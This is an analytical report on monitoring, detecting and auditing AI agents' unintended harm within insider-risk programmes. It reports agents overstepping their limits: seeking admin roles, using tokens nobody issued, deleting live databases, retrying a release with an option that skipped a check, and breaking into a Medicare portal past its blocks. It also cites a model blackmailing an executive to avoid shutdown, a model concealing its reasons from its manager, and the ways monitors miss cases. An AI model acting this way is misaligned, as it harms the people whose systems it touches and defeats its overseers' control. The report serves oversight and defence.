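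The broadest signal is an action that the task did not call for. Someone at Anthropic asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it sought a role with full administrative control. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Spotting these actions requires judging what the user meant. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question. That rule would probably have stopped the gym cancellation, but agents choose most details for themselves, so applying it strictly would also interrupt a lot of good work.

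Monitoring can more easily detect an agent using a credential that nobody issued for its task. One agent at Anthropic got a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. If the company has recorded what each token is for, an ordinary program can compare that purpose with the task. This check is weak for shared service accounts, which are meant to serve many purposes.

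A third signal is an agent moving from test to live systems. Anthropic counts it as an honest mistake when an agent believes a resource is only for testing and it turns out to be shared. The monitor therefore has to use the company's own inventory, rather than the agent's beliefs, to label systems as test or live. Planned releases also move from test to live systems every day, so an alert makes most sense when the task was confined to the test system.

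Irreversible operations, such as deletions, payments and emails to customers, are the easiest to list in advance. Most are legitimate, so the signal mainly identifies where a mistake would do the most harm. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that people should concentrate their attention before changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when an action affects someone other than the person who delegated it. They examined 63 public papers, technical documents and other sources about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only 6 clearly showed at what point someone could step in. Undocumented controls may exist, but a buyer relying on such material would learn far more about how an agent's actions are recorded than about how to stop it.

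The last signal is repeated attempts after a refusal. At Anthropic, an agent's command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. But persistence also helps make agents useful, and retrying after a network timeout is harmless, so a monitor has to distinguish refusals from technical failures.

Each signal is common in normal work, but several together are much rarer. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent used a token made for another purpose, crossed from staging to production and performed an irreversible operation. The retailer's case would be harder to detect. If the agent used its own token for a requested deletion but picked the wrong name, the irreversible operation might be the only signal.

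### How well automated reviewers perform

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of a reviewer built for this kind of failure. In auto mode, Claude Code skips most requests for human approval. Harmless actions such as reading files run without review, and a language model checks riskier ones before they run. The model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If its first answer is to block, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding.

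The first pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The second pass reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real overeager actions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the first pass to 17% after both. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

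The 17% is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases; the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. They therefore exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a reviewer to catch.

Human approval is a weak baseline for comparison. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. They might have been more careful on their own projects, and the commands were easier to recognise than a well-meant action that goes slightly too far. The published comparison also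 omits how often the testers and auto mode refused harmless commands in the study.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Because all the sessions had been flagged, these are not rates for ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic sells the product, and outsiders have not reproduced these figures. However, it reports the unflattering 17% alongside the better figures and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

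*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a result for formal monitors, which are programs that check a recorded trace against precisely stated rules. They caught most attacks but flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. This result may be closer to Anthropic's 0.4% than it looks, because Anthropic's figure is for single actions rather than whole runs. If every action has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a run of 87 actions is 1 − 0.996⁸⁷, or about 29%.

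The burden of a false alarm also depends on who handles it. When Anthropic's reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way to continue. A person has to intervene only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, whereas an analyst on an insider-risk team has to open every alert.

### A day of 20,000 tasks

Suppose a company's agents complete 20,000 tasks a day, 4 of them harmful. Its detector flags 90% of harmful tasks and 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it correctly flags 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 tasks and wrongly flags 19,996 × 0.01, or about 200. Under 2% of the roughly 204 alerts are for harmful tasks.

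If h of N tasks are harmful, and the detector has a detection rate r and a false alarm rate f, the share of alerts that are real is hr / (hr + (N − h)f). When h is tiny compared with N, false alarms far outnumber real alerts even if f is small. The company can raise the share by changing which tasks the detector examines. Suppose 400 of the tasks, including 3 of the 4 harmful ones, involve an irreversible action.

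| | All tasks | Tasks with an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a day | 20,000 | 400 |
| Harmful tasks | 4 | 3 |
| Correct alerts | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| False alarms | 200 | 4 |
| Total alerts | about 204 | about 7 |
| Share of alerts that are real | under 2% | 40% |

If each alert takes ten minutes to review, analysts spend 34 hours a day on alerts under the first arrangement and just over one hour under the second. To reach 40% while still examining all 20,000 tasks, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate to about one in 3,700 harmless tasks.

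The narrower arrangement cannot detect the fourth harm. If an agent enters the wrong tax rate in a price list, for example, the filter excludes the edit because anyone could reverse it, but customers pay the wrong price until somebody notices. The company would need another way to find such cases, such as checking a random sample of the remaining tasks.

The calculation also assumes that the detector is equally accurate on both sets of tasks. Harmless deletions look more like harmful ones than routine file reading does, so the false alarm rate could well be higher among the 400. If it were 5%, about 12% of the alerts would be real. That is still much better than 2%, and the difference matters more if analysts tire of false alarms, as the testers in Anthropic's study apparently tired of permission requests.

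### The Medicare portal

An accurate alert still has to arrive in time. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model on research questions, including one about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password.

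Nobody had delegated this access. OpenAI had given the model a question to answer from published statistics, and the company concedes in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government sites "in ways they were not authorised to". The agent was an outsider to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, so an insider-risk programme there would have had no reason to watch it. The case is useful here because documents tabled in parliament show how long detection and reporting took.

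OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to a generic inbox, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports is checked only once a day. Staff saw the email on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

The first delay ended only because of a different incident. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI began reviewing its earlier training and evaluation runs. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that this review found the Australian activity in mid-August.

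At least one of the signals was present in June. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the site's blocks had been telling the agent "no" and it had found a way around them. A monitor for repeated attempts after a refusal might have raised an alert that day. But the later review covered billions of runs, and even one false alarm in 10,000 would mean 100,000 false alarms per billion harmless runs.

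ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". After that month of checking, OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the statement relayed by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Both accounts say the model did not access individual patient records.

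The Australian government's systems missed the intrusion too, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). PocketOS's founder knew about his loss within minutes because the data was gone. The agent in the Medicare portal read files but left them in place, so Services Australia staff had no missing files to prompt them to investigate.

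## Whether insider-risk programmes should cover agents' mistakes

An insider-risk team that kept its old indicators would miss many of the mistakes agents make. Besides monitoring software, though, the team has analysts and lawyers who know how to investigate harm done through valid access, and a company could give them better indicators for agents. Whether the company should do so depends first on whom the programme counts as an insider.

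### Who counts as an insider

CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider threat as an insider using authorised access, "intentionally or unintentionally", to do harm. CISA divides unintentional harm into negligence and accidents. A negligent employee knows the rules and ignores them, for example by letting someone follow her through a secure door. In one example of an accident, an employee mistypes an email address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor.

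Other organisations also include mistakes in insider risk. When CISA released its guidance on insider threat teams in January 2026, it warned of threats "driven by intent or accident", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Publishes Insider Threat Management Resource*. INSA, a US association for the intelligence and national security community, lists accidental mistakes among the threats that insider risk management addresses. Since 2013, CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied insiders who cause harm unintentionally.

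Insider-risk programmes therefore often cover unintended harm already, but they usually don't cover non-human actors. CISA defines an insider as "any person" who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. The national policy that President Obama sent to federal agencies in 2012 also refers to a person with authorised access, and INSA refers to individuals. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2026) requires US defence contractors and their cleared employees to report anything that could affect an employee's eligibility for classified information. An agent is not an employee and holds no clearance, so its mistake has to be reported under that rule only if it could affect an employee's eligibility.

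SecureWorld reports that CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception from his department. CISA's definition would cover any resulting harm because a person uploaded the documents. If an agent had uploaded them there while preparing a contract, the definition would cover the incident only through whoever had delegated the access.

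A company could rely on that indirect route and treat every agent's mistake as an accident by its principal. This works reasonably well when an employee starts an agent in her own browser and watches it work, but badly when the agent runs every night from a shared service account and one person configured it, another instructed it and a third now maintains it.

### Where official guidance puts agents' mistakes

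CISA has also given advice about agents that go wrong, in the joint guidance already discussed, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. CISA (2026) announced the release on 1 May with five other agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. This report cites the guidance under ASD's ACSC, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre. It covers agents that exploit loopholes in their objectives, misinterpret what people want, or make things up when they lack knowledge. The agencies recommend human approval before an agent takes actions such as deleting critical records, and tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly.

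The agencies use the word "insider" only where someone is malicious. Their examples include an employee who misuses an agent and an agent that an attacker has taken over. They warn that governance mechanisms designed for people don't always work for agents. They also advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, which include measures such as access management, continuous monitoring and incident response.

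CISA's revised insider-threat guide followed four months later and, according to the press accounts mentioned earlier, does not cover agents' own mistakes. SecureWorld concludes that the guide is not a governance framework for agents and does not claim to be one. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* lists the guide's characteristics of an effective programme. An organisation could easily extend one of them to agents, which is controlling and tracking access to limit harm from both deliberate and accidental actions. It could not do the same with the guide's call to work directly with people who may be moving towards harmful behaviour. CISA has given no timetable for further revisions, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

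*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, handling and reporting incidents involving rogue agents. "Rogue" is a poor description of an agent that confused two names, so it is uncertain how many honest mistakes organisations will handle this way. But CISA has now twice addressed misbehaving agents outside its insider-threat guide. An organisation that follows its advice would find no instruction for or against sending an agent's mistake to the insider-risk team.

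### Replacing "person" with "entity"

Paul Martin, a former head of the UK government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer, who studies AI and security at the Alan Turing Institute, have argued for extending the definition of an insider to AI. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes a human insider as someone who "betrays trust" through conduct that could do harm. Organisations show trust when they grant access to what they value, and the insider betrays it by using that access harmfully or planning to. Martin and Mercer say the same definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". They first made this argument in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank.

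The replacement itself causes little trouble, because an organisation can give an agent access to valuable things and the agent can do harm with it. The word "betrays" is harder to apply. Betrayal normally means knowingly acting against someone to whom one owes loyalty, so few employers would say that a bookkeeper who transposes two digits in a payment has betrayed them, though she has let them down. The word fits no better when an agent deletes the wrong one of two similarly named databases.

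Elsewhere in the paper, Martin and Mercer define trust more broadly, as accepting vulnerability because of positive expectations about another's "intentions or behaviour". A retailer that expected its agent to delete only test databases had an expectation about behaviour, and the agent failed to meet it, whatever it intended. Martin and Mercer also adopt a model of trustworthiness with four dimensions (benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency) and judge that all but the first transfer reasonably well to AI. Deleting the wrong database is a failure of competence. They also treat intentionality as a matter of degree, with deliberate insiders at one end and unwitting ones at the other. According to the RUSI commentary, AI systems sometimes "unwittingly cause harm".

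Whether the definition covers honest mistakes therefore depends on whether betrayal requires disloyalty or only a harmful disappointment of trust. Both readings apply equally to people and agents, so neither justifies a programme that covers people's mistakes and ignores agents'. The paper's examples, though, mostly suit the reading that requires disloyalty. They include a language model that traded shares on an insider tip and hid its reasons from its manager, and models that researchers had trained to be covertly malicious. Martin and Mercer caution that such behaviour can have explanations that involve no intention to deceive.

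The broader reading also covers ordinary software. A nightly backup script has authorised access, the company relies on it, and a bug in it can destroy data. If every program with a valid password is an insider, the insider-risk team becomes responsible for most of the company's software. The broader reading needs another condition to separate agents from scripts, and discretion is a good candidate. A programmer decided in advance what the backup script would do, whereas the retailer's agent chose which databases to delete.

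*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026), published on the national security site Lawfare, proposes a condition of this kind for intelligence agencies. Melissa Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, would apply counterintelligence, the work of catching spies, to an AI system if an institution trusts it with access and some freedom to decide, it can influence what people there believe, and they cannot easily check how it reached its results. She excludes a model that only gives a wrong answer, fails a benchmark or has a software vulnerability.

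The retailer's agent had access and discretion but very little influence over what the company believed, so its mistake probably wouldn't meet her condition. An agent that drafts intelligence briefings and leaves out the one report that mattered would meet it, even if the agent had nothing resembling a motive. Graves compares this kind of omission to Israel's failure to foresee the 1973 Yom Kippur war. Israeli analysts had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations but discounted them because they assumed Egypt would not attack without air superiority.

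Her condition thus depends on the agent's role, not on whether it meant harm. It also draws attention to damage that is easy to overlook. When an agency discovers that an agent has distorted its analysis, it has to repair the agent and also deal with the decisions officials have already made based on the agent's work. Likewise, after the agent entered a wrong tax rate in a price list, somebody has to find the customers who overpaid.

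Graves's case for using counterintelligence methods is weaker for ordinary mistakes. She relies on cases of spies such as Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow while working in FBI counterintelligence and understood the system meant to detect people like him. Her main AI example is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. Counterintelligence assumes that the subject may be trying to mislead its monitors, but an agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake usually leaves a plain record of it.

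### The case for inclusion

Definitions only settle whether a programme may cover agents. Companies that sell security products have been the keenest to offer practical reasons why covering them might be useful. *Security Experts Discuss CISA's Insider Threat Guide Updates* (Alger, 2026) quotes Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, who counts agents with delegated privileges as insider threats because they have trust and authorised access. Rex Booth of SailPoint also includes them. Both companies sell tools for managing accounts and permissions, so they benefit when customers adopt this view. Still, a deleted database costs the retailer the same whether an employee or an agent deleted it.

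A better argument than equal damage for covering agents' mistakes is that nobody knows the cause when the alert arrives. Suppose the retailer's policy is to send deliberate harm to the insider-risk team and mistakes to the engineers. On Friday morning it has one line in a log, which would look the same after an honest mistake, a prompt injection, or a deletion that the administrator wanted and disguised as an accident. The retailer can't apply its policy until somebody investigates. Equal damage is a weak argument by itself, because a failed disk can destroy a database too and nobody would call the insider-risk team about that.

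If engineers always respond first, they may overwrite evidence while they restore the system. They may even ask the administrator to help, which is sensible if he is innocent but a serious mistake otherwise.

An insider-risk team is also well placed to look at the person and the agent together. ASD's ACSC and its partners use the term "confused deputy" for a case in which a user with few permissions gets an agent with more permissions to do something the user could not do directly. The agencies are describing an attack, but the same thing can happen innocently. A trainee might ask a finance agent for last month's salary costs and receive a list of everyone's pay. An engineer who saw only the agent's side would find a valid request and a correct answer, so an investigator has to know both the trainee's role and the agent's permissions to recognise what went wrong.

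FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* cites a bulletin from DCSA's Behavioral Threat Analysis Center, which found that 44% of surveyed organisations had minimal or no visibility into what their agents were doing. That is a good reason to monitor agents, but it doesn't show that the insider-risk team should do it rather than another team.

In *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, Schuett (2026) bases his argument on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and emphasises that agents can operate with legitimate credentials and improvise. But to Hugging Face, those agents were intruders. The attack is better evidence that OpenAI needed to monitor the agents it was running more closely than that Hugging Face needed a broader insider-risk programme.

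Supporters of inclusion can also appeal to consistency. If the programme deals with an employee who emails a document to the wrong customer, it seems odd to ignore the same email when her agent sends it. This argument is persuasive for leaks, but consistency may be a reason to exclude deletions. CISA's definition includes unintentional loss of resources, but nearly all its examples of accidents involve exposing information or letting an attacker in, such as clicking a phishing link or carelessly throwing away sensitive papers. When an employee accidentally deletes the wrong database, a software company would normally treat it as an outage and leave it to the engineers. Treating agents like people would therefore send many of their leaks to the insider-risk team and most of their deletions to engineering.

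### The case against

One objection is that insider-risk investigators look for guilt. In Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA preparing guide on insider threat* (2024), Robert Rohrer, deputy director of the National Insider Threat Task Force, described the work as "a behavioral monitoring tool" and not a typical IT security function. According to the article, human investigators are needed to assess factors such as intent. An agent's mistake involves no intent, so suspicion may shift to the person most closely involved, usually the employee who gave the instruction. Colleagues will notice this and may not report strange behaviour by their own agents.

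Modern programmes are gentler than this suggests. Aviv Nahum of Above Security, another vendor quoted by Alger, says the right response is sometimes an investigation, sometimes coaching and sometimes less access. Booth wants employees to feel safe reporting their mistakes early. These measures would help the employee, but coaching does nothing for an agent. Correcting an agent means changing its instructions, tools or permissions, which is engineering work. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to let the insider-risk team run the whole case, but a much weaker reason to stop it from taking an early look.

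Personnel procedures also transfer badly to agents. Martin and Mercer divide protective measures into those an organisation takes before trusting someone, those it takes afterwards, and foundations such as governance. They find rough equivalents. Tests of a model can stand in for vetting, and a model card, in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, can serve as a sort of CV. After deployment, the organisation can monitor an agent's behaviour much as it monitors staff.

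However, engineers hold most of the information needed for these checks. Martin and Mercer describe "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers modify an agent's prompts over time until its behaviour changes. The engineers' version history probably records these modifications, but the personnel department has no record of them.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. Insider-risk teams restrict their files to people who need to know, because the files may contain accusations of crime. If an agent's execution trace goes into such a file, the engineers who could fix the fault may be unable to read it. Access to the trace should still be limited, since it contains whatever the employee typed and possibly customers' data. The company could keep the trace in a restricted engineering record and use the insider-risk file only for the inquiry into the employee.

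Agents could also flood the team with alerts, as in the earlier example of about 200 false alarms a day. Besides the extra work, an analyst who closes hundreds of agent alerts as harmless will be inclined to close the next one too, even if an employee has used the agent to steal. A team that accepted every agent alert would therefore probably become worse at its original job. Passing on only alerts about irreversible actions would help, as would a separate queue for agents.

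The word "insider" may also suggest a motive. A legal commentary on Mondaq about the PocketOS deletion complains that most coverage described the agent as going "rogue" and then confessing. A company that thinks in those terms may replace the model when it should have issued a token with narrower permissions.

Covering agents' mistakes would also distort an insider-risk programme's statistics. Security Today reports that CISA's revised guide cites research putting the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days. Companies often notice a deleted production database within minutes. If they counted such deletions as insider incidents, the average would fall even if they were no faster at catching thieves. Companies would largely solve this problem by recording an incident's cause as unknown until someone has established it, and by counting agents' mistakes separately.

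The Mondaq commentary goes further and argues that the PocketOS deletion was a failure of governance and access control, including a token with too many permissions and the lack of human approval. It compares the agent's behaviour to what an unsupervised contractor with excessive access might have done.

Those were the right things to fix, but the comparison with a contractor doesn't take the case out of an insider-risk programme. CISA counts contractors as insiders, and programmes start by limiting access. Better access control can't prevent every mistake either. The retailer's agent needed permission to delete databases to do its task, so if someone had stored a live database among the test ones, even a carefully limited token could have let the agent delete it. The commentary makes a good case for making the people who manage access and infrastructure responsible for prevention, but it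 doesn't settle who should investigate an unexplained deletion.

### Four arrangements and one missing database

A company could divide this work in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | Who receives the alert | Who investigates an honest mistake | Who investigates suspected misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inclusion | Insider-risk team | Insider-risk team | Insider-risk team |
| Separate agent-safety function | Agent-safety team | Agent-safety team | Insider-risk team, after referral |
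| Reliability engineering | Engineers on call | Engineers and system owners | Insider-risk team, after referral |
| Shared intake, separate handling | Joint desk | Engineers and system owners | Insider-risk team |

Suppose the retailer's agent deletes the live supplier database on Thursday afternoon, mistaking it for a test copy with almost the same name. Staff notice at nine on Friday morning. The database provider keeps deleted databases for 48 hours, so the retailer has until Saturday afternoon to restore it. The administrator who gave the agent its instruction had resigned on Monday.

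Under full inclusion, the insider-risk team handles the incident, which looks like a clear case of revenge. The team suspends the administrator's account, calls the lawyers and tells the engineers to leave the system alone until it has copied the evidence. If the copying takes too long, the deadline passes and the retailer loses the database. The following week an analyst reads the trace, sees that the instruction was ordinary and closes the case. The administrator has spent his last weeks under suspicion, and nobody has asked why the agent confused the names. If he had caused the deletion on purpose, however, this arrangement would have been the best one for preserving the evidence against him.

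**A separate agent-safety function.** A team of specialists reads the trace and repeats the task fifty times on copies of the system, and the agent picks the wrong name in three runs. The team changes the deletion tool to show when someone last used a database, and checks whether the company's other agents have the same weakness. It learns more from the incident than any other team would. But it can't see personnel records and doesn't know about the resignation, so if the deletion had been deliberate, the team might have classified it as a misread instruction.

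Such a team is also expensive, and the Five Eyes agencies advise against treating AI security as a separate discipline. Graves suggests a version for intelligence agencies, an AI counterintelligence officer with a security clearance and enough technical knowledge to understand model audits. The officer would review which agents had used which data and recheck each model periodically, much as agencies reinvestigate cleared staff. One person could then assess both the employee and the agent. Few people have that combination of skills, and a retailer would struggle to hire one of them.

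**Reliability engineering.** The engineers on call have the supplier database running again by ten on Friday morning. Such repairs are their ordinary work, and the insider-risk team can't make them. Much of the Five Eyes advice suits the engineers, such as keeping earlier versions of an agent so that they can return to one that behaved well. The agencies also recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, which investigates how interactions between the parts of a system cause failures.

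Engineers mainly watch for things that stop working, though. If the agent had emailed the supplier list to a competitor, every system would have kept running and no engineer would have received an alert. Engineers also have little reason to suspect the administrator, and might give him access to the records that would show what he had asked the agent to do.

Under **shared intake with separate handling**, an insider-risk analyst and an on-call engineer receive the alert together. Whatever the cause, they first suspend the agent's token, copy the logs to a place that neither the agent nor the administrator can alter, and start restoring the database. The analyst then reads the administrator's instruction and checks whether the agent had taken in any outside text that contained commands. The request was ordinary, and the retailer had scheduled the migration a month before the administrator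 resigned, so the analyst hands the case to the engineers by noon. If the engineers later discover that he renamed the live database on Wednesday to resemble the test copy, they hand the case back.

The joint desk also needs a rule for how much suspicion justifies a referral to the insider-risk team. Let p be the probability that a person intended the harm, M the extra loss if the engineers handle a deliberate case alone, and H the extra loss if the insider-risk team takes over an honest mistake. Referral is worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)H, or equivalently when p > H / (H + M). If M is 19 times H, the desk should refer any case in which the probability of intent is above 5%.

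Nobody can measure these costs precisely, but the formula implies that the threshold should be low when deliberate harm is much worse than a needless inquiry. Most of the people referred to the insider-risk team may then be innocent, so the team should make its first inquiries discreetly and wait for better evidence before taking steps like suspending someone's account. A company that can't investigate discreetly has a higher H and should set a higher threshold.

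Suppose an agent mistakenly emails a retailer's supplier list to a competitor. The engineers can correct the agent, but they can't recall the email or decide whom the retailer must inform. According to Security Today, CISA recommends including legal and privacy staff in the group that governs an insider-threat programme. They should handle the consequences of the leak even when nobody suspects the employee whose access the agent was using.

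With shared intake, each handover takes time, and a case can stall if each team thinks the other has it, so the desk should name one owner for every case. An employee who disguises a harmful request well enough will still get past the analyst. The arrangement also depends on records that connect a deletion to an agent, an instruction and a person, because without them the analyst has only the log entry to work from.

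For a company that already has an insider-risk team and uses many agents, shared intake is probably the best of the four options. The strongest arguments for including agents' mistakes concern the first few hours, when the cause is unknown, while most objections concern what happens after that. Many small companies have no insider-risk team. At a company like PocketOS, the engineers will handle everything, and the most useful addition may be a short written rule about when they must stop and call a lawyer or an outside investigator.

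## Deciding which agents and actions to audit

An audit for unintended harm has to start with what could be damaged and work back to the agents that could damage it. It can't start with a suspect and trace the files they opened and the systems they used, as an insider inquiry usually does, because there is no suspect in a non-malicious failure.

The retailer would first list what would cause serious harm if it were lost, exposed or wrong, such as the supplier database, customers' addresses, outgoing payments and the price list. It would then identify which agents can change, delete or send each item. A payments agent that has worked for a year without a complaint belongs near the top of the audit list because its next mistake could be expensive, while an erratic agent that only drafts product descriptions for an editor belongs near the bottom. Ranking agents by how suspicious they look would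 probably reverse that order.

### Listing the agents

The retailer can't audit agents it doesn't know about, so it needs an inventory. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what an inventory should record: which agents exist, where they run, which systems they can reach, what credentials they hold, who approved them and who owns them now. The approver and current owner may differ because people change jobs while agents keep running. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, adds the model each agent runs on. Since Qu and colleagues found that the software around the model can matter more than the model, the inventory should also include the versions of that software and of the agent's standing instructions.

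The entry for the retailer's clean-up agent might name the head of database operations as the agent's owner, give the versions of its model, software and instructions, and list its two tools. It would also give the date of the last audit and describe the agent's token, which works only in the test project and expires after thirty days.

Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to catalogue an AI system's roles, keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong. If the retailer checks what uses each token it has issued, it will probably also discover agents that nobody registered. It will still miss agents that run in employees' own browser sessions, because they use the employees' logins. To find those agents, it has to ask staff or check what software their computers run.

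### How many organisations have an inventory

Only 21% of respondents to the survey behind *The Visibility Gap* said their organisation kept a real-time registry of its agents. Another 32% said theirs relied on records that were not updated in real time, 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had no registry and 9% were unsure. Strata Identity, which sells identity management software, paid for the survey. It had 285 respondents, according to *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*.

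Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, financed another Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write the questions. Of its 418 respondents, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so several times. The press release presents this as 82% of enterprises having unknown agents, but a company that has discovered an agent now knows about it. The discovery may mean that the company searches well, and some of the remaining 18% may not have looked. Respondents most often found unknown agents in internal scripts and automation (51%) and on platforms for building assistants (47%), so those are sensible places to search first.

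Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, commissioned a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers in July 2026. Decideo's *Etude Dataiku* reports that 90% were confident they could see every agent in their organisation, while 81% had no control over agents built outside approved systems. Báo Mới's *81% doanh nghiệp mất kiểm soát các Agent AI cho chính họ* says more mildly that the 81% lacked full oversight, so the exact wording of the question may matter. AvePoint, another software vendor, and Osterman Research surveyed 750 business leaders. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity.

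All four sponsors profit if readers conclude that companies have lost track of their agents. The respondents have some reason to exaggerate their diligence, and the published accounts mention no check of their answers against their companies' systems. The 21% figure for real-time registries doesn't measure how many companies have a complete inventory, because a registry can be up to date and still omit agents that nobody entered.

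### Permissions granted and permissions used

For each agent in the inventory, the auditor compares three lists: what the company meant to permit, what the agent's credentials allow, and what the agent did over a period such as the last ninety days.

Permissions that an agent never uses don't help it do its work, but they increase the damage it could do. Most respondents to a third Cloud Security Alliance survey agreed that agents often get more access than their tasks need, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). Even so, 57% had moderate or high confidence that their own organisation's agents had suitably limited access. Aembit, an access-management company, sponsored the survey, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Study Shows Problems in Distinguishing AI Agent from Human Actions*. The survey collected the opinions of 228 professionals, and measuring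 the excess access would require comparing the permissions each agent has with those it uses.

At PocketOS, the comparison would have shown that the domain token could delete volumes, but only if the auditor had checked which operations Railway's API accepted from that token. A list based on the token's stated purpose would have omitted the deletion permission.

An unused permission may still be necessary. A retailer's agent that updates the stock-taking database once a year appears not to need its access for the other eleven months. The retailer could remove the permission and restore it for the week of the stock-take, which is safer than leaving it in place all year. The retailer should tell the agent's owner before removing the permission, or the stock-take will fail.

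Any action by the agent that the company never meant to permit needs investigation, even if it caused no damage. Examples include the PocketOS agent's use of a token it had found and the gym assistant's cancellation of a stranger's booking. In both cases the server accepted the request, so auditors can identify such actions only by comparing what the agent did with a separate record of what people meant to permit.

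### Ranking the actions

Even a well-restricted agent may take thousands of actions a week, and the auditor has to choose among them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to require human approval for high-impact actions and to ensure that people can review, audit and, where necessary, reverse what agents do. It leaves organisations to decide which actions are high-impact. Three useful criteria are whether the company can undo the action, how many people or systems it affects, and how sensitive the data is. The retailer might apply them like this:

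| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Reach | Data | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up stock levels | Nothing to undo | None | Internal | Random sample |
| Rewrite a product description | Yes | Shoppers viewing that product | Public | Random sample |
| Change a tax rate in the price list | Yes, but customers may already have paid | Every customer | Public | Every case |
| Delete a test database | For 48 hours | One team, if it is the right database | Test data | Every case |
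| Copy payroll records into a report | Not once someone has read it | All staff | Personal | Every case |
| Email a file to a supplier | No | One outside company | Depends on the file | Every case |

In this table, a serious problem under any one criterion is enough for full review. If the retailer added up scores instead, an email to one supplier could miss full review because its reach is small, even though nobody can recall it. Using reach as a criterion also selects for review the wrong tax rate from the earlier example of 20,000 tasks a day, which a filter for irreversible actions missed.

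An action's rank should also depend on the route the agent uses to perform it. In April 2026, Railway customers could reverse a volume deletion made through the website but not one made through the API. The rank should also reflect what the action could affect if the agent is mistaken. Deleting a test database is harmless, but auditors are looking for cases where the agent wrongly believes the database is a test one.

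Many companies already apply some version of this ranking. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that in Strata's survey, 69% of respondents required human approval before agents accessed sensitive data, 68% for system changes and 62% for financial transactions. Only 51% required it for granting permissions, which should probably rank higher because a mistaken grant increases the damage that later mistakes can do.

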